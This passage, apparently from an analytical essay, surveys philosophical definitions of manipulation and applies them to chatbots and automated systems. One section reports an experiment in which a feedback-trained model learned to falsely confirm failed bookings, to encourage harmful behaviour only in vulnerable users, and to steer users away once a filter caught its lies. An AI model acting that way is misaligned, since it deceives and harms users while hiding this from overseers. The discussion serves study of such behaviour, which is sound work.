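| Threatening to become cold or sulky | Misses it if the threat is true | Covers it |
| Being charming | Usually misses it | Unclear |

Klenk groups charm with the pressuring tactics, but it is hard to say how refusing a charming chatbot would hurt a user, unless the user feels bad about disappointing it.

### Joining the accounts with "or"

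Each account covers much of what the other misses, so several philosophers have combined them. Joel Rudinow did so in 1978, starting with a definition on which people manipulate by deception, pressure or playing on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure as a separate item because he decided that it is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

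In Rudinow's main example, which Barnhill retells, a man is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife tries to seduce him into staying home. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she admits it at once. She is playing on what she takes to be a weakness, without hiding anything or threatening him with a penalty for going. The clause about perceived weakness may therefore cover charm. A developer could apply it by comparing what a chatbot sends to users who have mentioned being lonely with what it sends to everyone else.

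Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation has elements of both deception and coercion. That describes many real manipulators, but it doesn't work as a definition, because manipulation can also be peer pressure without deception or misdirection without pressure.

Kenton's group adapted the "or" approach to AI in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). On their definition, a system's communication is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for any of three reasons:

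- the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not complying.

The definition doesn't require intent. A response benefits the system if it serves the objective the system was trained on, for example by earning a higher reward. Kenton's group included this benefit condition to separate manipulation that the objective encourages from manipulation that happens by mistake. The condition makes sense for finding faults in training, but it is awkward as a rule about how to treat users. If a chatbot trained to prolong conversations made a user feel guilty about leaving, and the user stayed, that would be manipulation. If another chatbot had learned the same tactic by imitating human writing, and its objective didn't reward it, its reply would count as an error, even though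 the user would feel just as guilty.

The pressure clause also has a gap. One of the group's own examples of a manipulative tactic is suggesting that a person's friends would disapprove of a choice, but that disapproval would come from the friends, not from the system. If the suggestion is true and the person thinks it over calmly, none of the three reasons seems to apply. Deleting the words "from the system" would fix this, but then a chatbot that warned someone about a parking fine would also be applying pressure.

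### What the "or" costs

Klenk objects that a definition of this kind inherits the false positives of its parts. Its clauses are joined by "or", so a reply counts as manipulative if it meets any one of them. Suppose that, out of a hundred innocent replies, the bypass clause flags five, the trickery clause three and the pressure clause four. The combined definition flags at least five and as many as twelve, depending on how much the groups overlap. The advantage is that it misses only the manipulation that all three clauses miss.

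Kenton's group acknowledges some of these false positives, including stories that play on the emotions and jokes that briefly create a false belief. They suggest a system might avoid some of them by making clear that it is providing entertainment. Klenk mentions a more general fix, which is to treat the clauses as family resemblances, so that meeting just one is not enough. That would reduce the false positives, but someone would have to decide how much resemblance is enough.

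His other objection is that each part calls for a different remedy, so a company that promises "non-manipulation" would always have to say which kind it means. Regulators and ethicists would also need different moral reasons for objecting to different kinds, which makes a single response harder.

This seems a larger problem for a theory than for a standard. To know what to change, an engineer needs a specific finding, such as that a chatbot repeats a request after a refusal, rather than just that it "manipulates". A standard could require evaluators to name the clause that each finding rests on. Klenk concedes that "or" definitions do better when practical considerations count, and compares them with the classifiers that companies already use to detect hate speech. He still expects serious obstacles, because a classifier for manipulation would need much context that is hard to identify and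 represent.

### Manipulation as a mistake

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle tries to explain trickery and pressure with a single account. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning against her own better judgment. On his view, giving in to pressure is therefore a mistake, just as adopting a false belief is, and all manipulation is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. He defends this "Mistake Account" at book length in *Manipulation* (2025).

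Weakness of will fits some cases, such as a user who decides to cancel and still thinks she should, but stays subscribed because she can't face another tearful message. But Faden's patient may reasonably judge that the doctor's goodwill matters more to him than winning an argument about a drug. If so, the physician's pressure works even though the patient acts on his better judgment. The Encyclopedia leaves open whether Noggle's claim about weakness of will is convincing, and cites criticism by Shlomo Cohen.

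Noggle could reply that a patient who makes a sensible trade has struck a bargain rather than been manipulated. But a tactic would then become less manipulative as it became more burdensome, because giving in to avoid a heavy burden is more likely to be sensible. If a chatbot made users go through sixty menus to cancel, staying subscribed might be the rational choice, while six menus might only wear them down. An account that didn't count the sixty menus as manipulative would have to be paired with a rule against coercion or obstruction to prohibit them.

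A developer could find out which description fits her users by asking people who intend to cancel whether they think they should, recording whether they cancel after talking to the chatbot, and asking them again the next day. Those who stayed but still think they should have left probably acted akratically. Those who now say that leaving wasn't worth the trouble made a judgment about the effort involved, so under the Mistake Account the pressure would be manipulative only if it involved some other mistake.

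### No sharp boundary

In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. Cohen argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are so interwoven in ordinary life that it makes little sense to define manipulation by contrasting them. People perceive an influence as manipulation when it looks to them like operating a machine. Many features can contribute to this impression, including exploiting a person's vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, affecting the person in unwanted ways and departing from what people expect in the situation. No single feature is required, and most vary by degree, so influence shades gradually from innocent to manipulative.

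Cohen's view also changes what a finding of manipulation would mean because, according to the Encyclopedia, he counts many influences that ease social awkwardness as manipulation and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an issue for September 2026 in which Noggle and Cohen respond to each other.

A developer who accepted Cohen's view could ask people to score each reply on several features instead of labelling it manipulative or not, but she would still need to choose a cut-off for release, which the view doesn't provide. People may also interpret the same reply differently. Someone who has read the chatbot's instructions may see a script for keeping users engaged, while a lonely user sees a friend who will miss her.

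Other philosophers care less about where the boundary lies. The Encyclopedia quotes Barnhill's later suggestion that applied ethicists identify the specific feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein likewise thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against some forms of manipulation. A developer who took this advice could forbid a chatbot to repeat a request after a clear refusal, except for urgent medical reminders, without deciding whether every such request is manipulative.

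## Can a process test apply to a system that may have no intentions?

A rule against repeating a request after a refusal applies to a chatbot whatever its intentions, and even if it has none. Most process accounts also require intention. Renzo, Gorin and Noggle, for example, all count only deliberate influence as manipulation. To label a chatbot's behaviour as manipulation under one of these accounts, a labeller would have to find that the chatbot intended to mislead or pressure someone, even though it may have no intentions.

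Philosophers have good reason to make intention a condition of manipulation. Without it, a railway clerk who misread a timetable would count as manipulating the passenger who missed her train because of the mistake.

The intention behind manipulation doesn't have to be elaborate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator may just aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how, without being aware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents seem designed to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Young children can also behave manipulatively before they can form complicated intentions. But Joan and the children want something from other people, and it is unclear whether a trained model wants anything.

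### A design nobody chose

Many websites run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compare the results. Klenk borrows an example from Harry Brignull, who writes about deceptive web design. In the example, software runs the test and automatically installs the winning version.

Suppose a hotel's software assembles booking pages from a library of stock elements, and the page that gets the most bookings has a ten-minute countdown clock next to a price that never changes. Visitors who see the clock think they have to hurry. If the manager had put it there to make them think so, this would clearly be trickery. But the manager only asked for more bookings and never looked at the page. The programmer wrote the clock for sales that do end, and the software only compared booking rates.

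The trickery account doesn't count this as manipulation, because nobody meant to trick anyone. Klenk considers this a serious gap. He thinks manipulation emerging from automated systems could become a much greater danger than deliberate manipulation by people using AI.

### Ways to answer

The Encyclopedia's March 2026 revision discusses a similar algorithm and lists several answers without choosing one. The simplest is to drop the intent condition, which some laws already omit. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that financial market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Recent philosophical definitions also differ. Renzo's account (2025) requires intention, while Cohen's (2025) makes it one of the optional features.

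If manipulation didn't require intent, a railway clerk who gave the wrong train time by mistake would count as a manipulator. This misclassification matters less for a design standard than for a theory of blame, since a developer mainly needs to know whether a model will keep doing something. But calling every recurring error manipulation would be confusing. If a chatbot gives the wrong train times in a million conversations, the engineer needs to correct the timetable, not the way the chatbot influences people.

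Another answer is to say that manipulation requires intent and conclude that machines don't manipulate. This is consistent, but a standard against manipulation would then permit the hotel's clock, and the developer would need a second rule to forbid it. As more influence came from automated systems, the second rule would come to cover most cases.

Jessica Pepp and her co-authors take a middle position, holding that manipulation in the full sense requires intent but that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm writes of "manipulation-like" influence. These proposals let people talk about the clock without attributing a mind to the software, but a labeller would still need to know how closely a reply must resemble human manipulation, and in which respects.

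One could also call an algorithm manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to keep it from influencing users manipulatively. A regulator could apply this standard by asking the hotel's supplier for its test records. But it has two problems as a definition. If two companies released identical chatbots and only one had tested its chatbot properly, only the other company's would count as manipulative. The definition is also circular, because judging whether the designer took enough care requires already knowing which kinds of influence are manipulative.

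### The indifference account

Klenk's own answer is to look for a missing concern instead of a bad intention. On his indifference account, an influence is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

- it aims at a particular effect on the person;
- the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain the choice of this means.

One of Klenk's examples is a fraudster who uses AI to write a text message that seems to come from a parent's distressed child. On the trickery account, this is manipulation because the fraudster intends to deceive the parent. On Klenk's account, it is manipulation because the fraudster will use whatever works, and here deception works. Klenk originally called this attitude carelessness but changed the word because manipulators often plan with great care.

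Neither condition requires a mind, because Klenk allows an aim to be a function. For example, the function of a video site's "watch next video" option may be to keep people watching. If its function does not include revealing reasons, such as why the next video is worth seeing, the option is manipulative. The hotel's clock also meets both conditions, because the software installed it to raise bookings and would have installed it whether or not the price was about to change.

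The account also covers pressure that is applied openly. The companion chatbot's six cancellation menus give the user no reason to stay, and they remain manipulative even after the operator discloses their purpose.

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A developer could give the health assistant's conversations to a second copy of the model, instructed only to explain the relevant considerations. If the copy mentions salt where the original told the user to be ashamed, the difference is a sign of indifference. However, the comparison depends on how well the copy judges which considerations are relevant. Klenk admits that "revealing reasons" needs a more detailed specification, so the developer would still have to decide which reasons count.

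### Incentives and planning

Carroll and colleagues look for substitutes for human intention in how a system learns and behaves. They analyse manipulation by AI along four axes:

- *Incentives:* whether the training setup rewards the system for changing people.
- *Intent:* whether the system acts on such an incentive as part of something like a plan.
- *Covertness:* how far people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
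- *Harm:* how far the influence leaves people worse off, which depends on the baseline.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training or reduces its loss, the score that training tries to lower. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to connect a system's decisions, the things they affect and the reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path from its decisions to its reward runs through that thing. For the companion chatbot, one path might start with a reply that makes the user feel guilty, pass through her decision to renew her subscription, and end at the reward. If the reward instead came from experts who never met the user and scored the replies only for accuracy, the path through her guilt would disappear.

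A developer could draw this diagram before training begins, without a theory of machine minds. But deciding what to include is difficult because people's beliefs and preferences don't separate neatly. A model can also learn manipulation from sources other than the reward, such as guilt trips in novels it imitates, so Carroll and colleagues say developers must examine the whole training setup and not only the objective.

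A system may also fail to act on an incentive, for example because it had too little data or training, so the researchers add intent. They say a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not relieve designers of responsibility.

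Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use the same idea to interpret the phrase "purposefully manipulative" in a June 2023 draft of that law. They report a test by Hal Ashton, on which a system aims at an outcome through an action if:

1. other actions are possible;
2. the system can recognise when the outcome happens;
3. the system predicts that the action will lead to the outcome;
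4. the outcome is advantageous to the system.

The hotel's software arguably passes this test for bookings. It had other pages to choose from, it records bookings, its trial data predict that the clock will increase them, and its objective is to increase them. But it has no record of what visitors believe and can't recognise when a visitor has formed a false belief about the deadline. So on Ashton's conditions it intends the bookings but not the deception, and the trickery account requires an intention to deceive.

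A language model is harder to judge. Carroll and colleagues cite contested evidence that such models represent the mental states of the people who wrote their training text. If a chatbot also represents what its user believes, it might meet the conditions for deception. But the third condition is hard to check because it depends on what the model predicts, and the model's representation of the world is implicit and difficult to inspect.

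Another test relies on behaviour. Kenton and his co-authors roughly define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A developer could test the companion chatbot on simulated users who ignore guilt but respond to flattery. If it switched to flattery and kept as many subscribers, it was probably using guilt to keep subscribers. If it continued to use guilt without success, it may only have copied a pattern from its training data.

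Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition without intent would cover too much. Their example is a system that takes a covert, harmful action while it is still exploring, which seems more like an accident than manipulation. Exempting exploration would be awkward in a standard, though. The hotel's software shows the clock to a random tenth of visitors during the trial and to everyone afterwards. If exploration doesn't count, the software manipulates only the later visitors, although both groups see the same false deadline. On Klenk's account, both groups are manipulated, because the software was never searching for a page that informed them. That seems the better result for anyone trying to protect visitors.

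### A model trained on user feedback

An early experiment showed that reward can produce manipulative behaviour without anyone asking for it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

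The experiment used about 128,000 opening prompts in 28 sub-environments across four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking assistance, advice about risky actions and political questions. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel at all.

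The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to encourage those users in harmful behaviour while treating the others appropriately. The background descriptions of these vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers left out those hints.

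Adding safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In another attempt, a second language model removed harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

There was clearly an incentive by Carroll's analysis, because the reward depended on the user's reaction. Random error is also an implausible explanation, because the model treated vulnerable users differently. The change from lying to steering looks like the adaptation that Kenton's test requires, but it happened through retraining. It shows that the training process adapted, but not whether the model planned anything during a conversation.

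Williams and colleagues also had a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often expressed a willingness to manipulate users for their own good. It rarely expressed openly harmful motives. The researchers don't treat this as proof of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. An auditor who relied on this reasoning would often find stated concern for the user in conversations that harmed them.

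The experiment had no real users, and the researchers say its setup for advice about risky actions is unrealistic. They found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They argue that the results should still be taken seriously because the effect needs only a small minority of users who reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge from ratings alone, but not how often this happens in products.

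### Does the indifference account condemn everything that sells?

Suppose a shoe shop trains a chatbot to maximise sales, and it learns to tell hikers that a certain boot is waterproof. The boot is waterproof, and the hikers want dry feet. But training reinforced this claim because it sold boots, and would have reinforced a false claim if that had sold more. On Klenk's definition, the true claim is manipulative for the same reason the false one would be. Klenk himself warns that generative AI might be necessarily manipulative on his account, which would blur the line between its legitimate and illegitimate uses.

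Klenk's method for detecting indifference gives a more sensible result than his definition. A chatbot that aimed to reveal reasons would also mention that the boot is waterproof, so comparing the two messages shows nothing wrong. The results differ because the definition depends on why the system produced the message, while the comparison uses only the message's content.

A developer could use the comparison to check single replies, since it flags the sales chatbot only when the reply that would sell best differs from the one that would inform best. The definition is more useful for reviewing a training setup, because it identifies chatbots that are accurate only as long as accuracy is rewarded. It would be a reason to test the shop's chatbot on a boot that leaks, where an accurate answer could lose the sale.

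The developer could also change what explains the messages, for example by having the chatbot maximise sales using only claims that are true and relevant to the customer. The chatbot would still choose between mentioning waterproofing and replaceable soles according to which sold more boots, but either would be a reason to buy the boot. Klenk's conditions don't settle how much of the explanation has to come from the aim of revealing reasons. Relying on a filter is also risky, because the model in the booking experiment found a tactic that the filter didn't catch.

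This repair would probably work less well for engagement, since much of what keeps people in a conversation gives them no reason to stay. But a system can optimise its effect on people without being indifferent. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve students' results. The software must change what students believe to be useful, so a ban on all intentional influence would rule it out. The indifference account can allow it if the exercises help students see why an answer is right.

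### Does it pass a sincere but misleading system?

Suppose developers train a medical chatbot to explain the evidence to patients, but they use a mistaken guideline, and the chatbot persuades a patient to stop taking a drug he needs. The aim of revealing reasons explains what the chatbot told him, so on Klenk's account it didn't manipulate him. That seems right, because a doctor with an outdated textbook can also misinform patients without manipulating them. A standard would therefore need a separate rule about accuracy.

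Sincerity is a poor excuse for bad methods. Suppose the developers of a stop-smoking chatbot believe only terror can make smokers understand the danger, so they train it to describe suffocation until users can't think about anything else. The indifference account seems to permit this because the developers chose the method to reveal reasons. Hanna's account would not, since the users' deliberation gets worse. Noggle's account has a similar problem with a racist who stirs up fears he considers appropriate.

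In a more ordinary case between these two, developers ask labellers to reward replies that explain things well, but the labellers give higher ratings to confident replies. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may be why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. The training selected replies that appeared to reveal reasons, even though the developers wanted replies that actually did so.

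Whether this chatbot passes depends on what "function" means. If a reply's function is what the developers intended, the chatbot passes. If its function is the effect that training selected it for, the chatbot fails, because training selected for the labellers' approval. Klenk can't easily define function by the developers' intention, because his account also has to cover the hotel's clock, which nobody intended to create a false deadline. The developers could find out how serious the problem is by asking medical experts whether the highest-rated replies had better evidence behind them or only sounded more certain.

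## Which everyday persuasion would a ban on non-rational influence wrongly forbid?

A developer who can't establish what a chatbot intends, or what its replies are for, might try a blunter process test and allow it to influence people only through facts and arguments. According to *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012), most writers on medical ethics already count everything between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation.

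Philosophers usually object to such a strict ban with counterexamples. These are worth considering separately because they don't all challenge the ban for the same reason, so a revision that permits one can still forbid another.

### Pictures, imagination and a good suit

A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet probably learns nothing from it, because he already knew that smoking damages lungs. The photograph works through disgust and fear. Yet such warnings are not obviously manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and neither are graphic films about texting while driving. People can know a fact and still give it almost no weight when they choose. A picture that corrects this may improve their reasoning, so a labeller can't treat a lack of new information as a sign of manipulation.

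Appeals to the Golden Rule also depend on feeling. A parent whose son has taken another child's toy might ask him how he would like it if someone took his. The Encyclopedia says it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative, even when they draw more on feelings than on facts. Many people come to see that an act is cruel by imagining themselves on the other side, so the feeling helps them recognize a reason not to do it. If a user were drafting a vicious message to his sister, a strict ban would stop an assistant from asking him to imagine opening it.

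Dressing up for a job interview needs a different defence. A good suit is little evidence of what the candidate is usually like, and if it sways the interviewer, it may make her judgement slightly worse. Klenk, who takes the example from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions*, still doesn't think it looks like manipulation. The likely explanation is that every candidate dresses up and every interviewer knows it. An influence can apparently be innocent without improving anyone's reasoning, as long as both sides understand the convention.

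### Taking someone's word, and other shortcuts

A tourist asks a stranger the way to the station, hears "second left" and goes. The stranger gives no argument, and the tourist doesn't check the answer. If influence counted as rational only when the listener weighed the evidence herself, most of what people learn from each other would come from non-rational influence.

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, the philosopher Neil Levy suggests a more generous standard, under which a process is part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. He thinks the mechanisms by which people weigh testimony according to its source very plausibly qualify, which would make trusting a good source a way of reasoning. Users take a chatbot's word in the same way many times a day, and the developer owes them accuracy more than a proof with every answer.

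Mental shortcuts (heuristics) can also serve people well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that many are good rules to reason with and that people can set them aside when they see a better way. More deliberation can even make a choice worse. Levy cites an experiment in which expert handball players picked worse options when they had time to reflect than when they had to answer at once. An assistant that answered "which of these two chargers should I buy?" with a dozen considerations might not help the user.

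Parmer also warns that a designer can use people's good reasoning to lead them towards the designer's own ends. For example, a shopper might sensibly assume that a shop's chatbot lists the most suitable charger first. If a manufacturer has paid for the top position, the shop is exploiting her good reasoning. An auditor therefore can't rule out manipulation just by showing that the user reasoned well.

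### Courtship and tact

According to the Encyclopedia, the philosopher Sarah Buss holds that manipulation and deception pervade human life and are "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is courtship. People falling in love time their messages, hide their nerves and show themselves at their best, and Buss thinks romance may require a good deal of behaviour that we could fairly call manipulation. She also argues that manipulation usually leaves the choice with the target, and that an autonomous person would not always have reason to reject it.

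In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler disagree with Buss about autonomy. They suggest that wrongful seduction is wrong because it deceives, and that deception is wrong because it violates the deceived person's autonomy. This view would condemn a lie about being single but not a well-timed message. It seems easier to turn into a rule than Buss's, though it covers only the deceptive part of courtship.

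In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go well. A host might do this by praising a shy guest's work in passing and seating her beside someone talkative. Cohen argues that this kind of influence helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. Telling the guest why she has no reason to feel shy, for example, would probably make her feel worse.

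The case for allowing tact applies fairly well to an AI assistant. A user who is embarrassed about his debts may need the assistant to begin kindly before he can take in a repayment plan. The case for allowing courtship applies badly, because two people on a date both understand how courtship works and can both be hurt by it, whereas a companion chatbot risks nothing and its operator may earn money from the user's attachment. Buss's example shows that intimate influence can be good between people, but it does not justify an operator in having its product court subscribers.

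### A reply to someone who wants to quit

Suppose a user writes that she hasn't smoked for four days and badly wants a cigarette. A good assistant might answer warmly, tell her that four days is an achievement, and describe a man who kept a photograph of his daughter where his cigarettes used to be. It might then suggest chewing gum, a walk or a call to a friend, in that order.

A strict ban on non-rational influence would forbid nearly all of this. The warmth isn't evidence, and the user already knew how many days it had been. One man's story is weak evidence of anyone else's chances. Some users will choose gum because it comes first in the list.

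The developer could try to comply by having the assistant send a flat paragraph on nicotine withdrawal. But she is struggling, and she may take a cold reply as a sign that nobody cares whether she smokes. Removing the warmth replaces one non-rational influence with another that is probably worse for her. Reordering the list would also replace one influence with another, because the assistant must put something first.

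### Ninety survive, ten die

The framing effect in medical decisions is also the standard example of an unavoidable influence. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and if she gives both figures, she still has to put one first.

Aliza Olive and her colleagues analysed transcripts of 70 meetings between physicians and families in paediatric intensive care and found nudging in 63 of them, according to the trade article *Ethical considerations if doctors persuade patients*. One technique was gain framing, which emphasises the benefits of an option.

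Some defenders of nudges argue that the surgeon doesn't manipulate the patient by choosing a frame deliberately, because she has to frame the decision somehow. The Encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded underground train to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. When he notices a rival for the same job, he deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. The fact that Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some people doesn't excuse his bumping the rival on purpose.

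The story shows why the argument from inevitability fails. The surgeon has to use some frame, but she can avoid choosing one *because* it will produce the answer she wants, just as Jones could have avoided aiming at his rival. Still, the story doesn't prove that she manipulates anyone. Jones's shove would be wrong on an empty platform too, and it serves only Jones. The surgeon, by contrast, may believe the operation is the patient's best chance, or may have started with survival because he looked terrified and she wanted him to be able to listen.

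The surgeon can also give both figures, telling the patient that out of a hundred patients, ninety survive and ten die, and then ask him to explain the risk in his own words. Gerd Gigerenzer teaches laypeople and experts to use formats such as absolute risks, and in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* he objects to justifying nudges on the grounds that people lack rationality. If the patient still agrees to the operation after considering the ten deaths, the wording probably didn't decide the matter for him. If he changes his mind, the surgeon has learned that he needs more time.

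A developer can test a medical chatbot for deliberate bumping without knowing its intentions. She could give it pairs of treatments with identical statistics and vary only which one the clinic profits from. If the chatbot describes the profitable treatment by its survival rate and the other by its death rate, it is choosing frames for their effect on the patient's decision. A chatbot that framed all treatments the same way would pass this test, although its framing could still bias every patient towards surgery.

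Randomising the frame would remove the bias towards the clinic, but each patient would still hear one wording first. In Australian elections, some voters number the candidates from top to bottom. One estimate puts them at 0.7% of all voters, enough to decide some seats. Drawing the ballot order by lot is fair to the candidates but doesn't improve the votes. Instead of shuffling a list of options, an assistant usually does better to sort it by something the user cares about, such as price, and tell her so, because the order then gives her information.

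### When the feeling fits the facts

The most natural way to repair the ban is to count fitting emotions as reasons. Fear is a fitting response to real danger, so a picture that makes a smoker afraid of lung disease would count as rational persuasion. Appeals to the Golden Rule would also be allowed, since discomfort is a fitting response to one's own cruelty.

This invites the Encyclopedia's objection that someone must still sort the manipulative appeals from the rest. If "fitting" just means "produced without manipulation", the repair is circular. A labeller would be told that the lung picture is allowed because the smoker's fear is fitting, and that the fear is fitting because nobody manipulated the smoker.

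We can avoid the circle by tying fit to facts that a person can check without using the idea of manipulation. For fear, these include whether the danger exists, how likely and how serious it is, and whether the choice at hand affects it. Suppose an assistant tells a parent about one child who had a terrible reaction to a common medicine. Even if the story is true, a parent who hears only the story will fear the reaction far too much if it happens to one child in a million. Adding the rate, and the danger of leaving the illness untreated, would bring the fear closer to the facts. A labeller could check both in medical references.

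The facts still don't determine exactly how much fear is right. Two sensible patients can hear about the same 10% risk of death and feel very different levels of alarm, depending on their age, their children and what their illness is like. The repair can identify gross exaggeration but not fine adjustments. It also has trouble with influences that aren't presented as responses to any fact. Praise for four days without a cigarette fits an achievement, but nobody wants to forbid the friendly tone in which an assistant explains a train timetable, even though that tone doesn't fit any particular fact.

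### Are nudges a way of giving reasons?

Levy offers a bolder solution in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). He argues that most nudges don't bypass reasoning, because well-designed ones present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons. A frame or a default often works as an implicit recommendation. When the surgeon says that 90% survive, the patient infers that the surgeon favours the operation, and it is rational to follow a qualified adviser.

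One of Levy's examples concerns lung specialists deciding whether to order a scan for a hypothetical patient. Given only the symptoms, 54% ordered it. When the description added that a scan had already been ordered but not yet carried out, 71% let it go ahead. The experimenters took this for an irrational bias, since the symptoms were the same. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the symptoms call for.

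Bad nudges remain possible on this view, but they resemble lies and weak arguments more than hypnosis. They give people bad reasons.

Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, raises several objections. Suppose shoppers know that a supermarket shelves its products at random. Nobody is recommending anything, yet Grundmann is sure they would still slightly favour products at eye level, because reaching for them takes less effort. He doesn't cite a test of this, though voters who number ballots from top to bottom give it some support. Frames also influence people who consider a hypothetical case that no speaker has put to them. And defaults can influence people more than the evidence they provide warrants. Politicians and physicians have long urged people to become organ donors, but donation rates depend heavily on whether people must opt in or out.

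Grundmann accepts that Levy can explain many nudges as reasons, but thinks the account is weakest for nudges that work through feelings. In an imagined case, a public relations manager persuades loyal party members that their leader is guilty of murder by making him look unsympathetic and suspicious. The leader is in fact guilty, and good evidence exists. But the members would have come to the same belief even if there had been no evidence, so the nudge didn't make them responsive to it. Grundmann calls his judgement tentative because psychologists still know too little about how nudges work.

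A related dispute concerns "nudges to reason", which are meant to make people more receptive to evidence. Geoff Keeling argued that Levy had not shown that these nudges respect autonomy. Levy answered in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that Keeling had at most shown that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways. A developer could accept this modest defence, since she has to examine particular uses anyway.

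Levy's account is useful to a developer even if Grundmann is right about the psychology. If putting an option first implies a recommendation, that recommendation can be true or false. A chatbot that lists a sponsored charger first implies that the charger suits the user best, and the developer can check whether it does. She can also test how much of the effect of position comes from the implied recommendation. One group of users would see the options in random order, with a statement of which one the chatbot recommends and why. Another group would see the recommended option at the top with no comment. If position alone leads more people to choose that option than the open recommendation does, something other than advice is probably influencing them, and a truthful recommendation wouldn't fully excuse that influence.

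### Permission and custom

Perhaps an influence is acceptable if the person asked for it. A user who is trying to quit smoking might tell the assistant on Monday to be tough with her if she weakens. If it sharply reminds her on Thursday of what she said, she can hardly complain that it acted without her permission. The same message would be intrusive to a user who had only asked where to buy cigarettes.

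A rule would need to respect the limits of a request. Someone who asks an AI to be tough with her about quitting probably wants it to repeat her reasons for quitting, not to call her a failure. She may also withdraw the request when it matters most. A clause in the terms of service doesn't count as a request. *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* gives its conclusion in its title, and if that holds generally, an operator can't infer permission from the fact that a nudge works.

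Requests also can't justify the ordinary cases, because nobody asks an assistant in advance for a friendly tone or a sensible order of options. These are acceptable for a reason closer to custom, as with wearing a suit to an interview. Greenspan argues that manipulation involves setting up unfair terms of social exchange, and the Encyclopedia notes that she thinks those terms vary with the relationship. For example, a bluff is fair in poker but unfair between a doctor and a patient.

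Custom gives a developer some guidance in settings that users choose and understand, such as a role-playing game or debate practice. It is less reliable for ordinary conversation, because people have had little time to settle what a chatbot's warmth means, and some will read it as politeness and others as affection. Custom can also make abuses seem acceptable. If every hotel site showed a false countdown clock, visitors would come to expect one, but those who still believed it would be no better off.

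### Calling manipulation neutral

A more drastic answer is to concede that all these influences are manipulation but deny that manipulation is bad in itself. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use "manipulation" roughly as a synonym for influence. Cohen defines it more narrowly but argues that no single feature that makes acts wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case.

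This permits the suit and the encouragement of the shy guest. But as the Encyclopedia points out, we would still have to distinguish the wrongful cases. A labeller who learned that the encouragement and a cruel guilt trip were both manipulation, and that only one was forbidden, would still not know how to tell which.

The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong just for being manipulation, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some independent right. A developer could then replace the ban with a list of rights, such as a right not to be deceived about prices, and tie each finding to a specific right. Gibert's critics can ask whether such a list would cover every wrongful case, and a repeated, truthful appeal to guilt is a good test. If the list included a right against having one's reasoning undermined, it would reintroduce the process test.

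### A rule in writing

Of these repairs, fitting emotion is the one a developer could most easily write down, provided that she ties it to checkable facts and borrows Levy's idea of implicit recommendations. Her rule might read:

> The assistant may use tone, stories, wording and order to draw attention to a fact if the fact is true and matters to the user's decision, and the reply states it plainly. It must not make a risk or benefit seem larger or more common than the evidence supports. If its wording or order implies a recommendation, it must be able to state that recommendation openly and truthfully.

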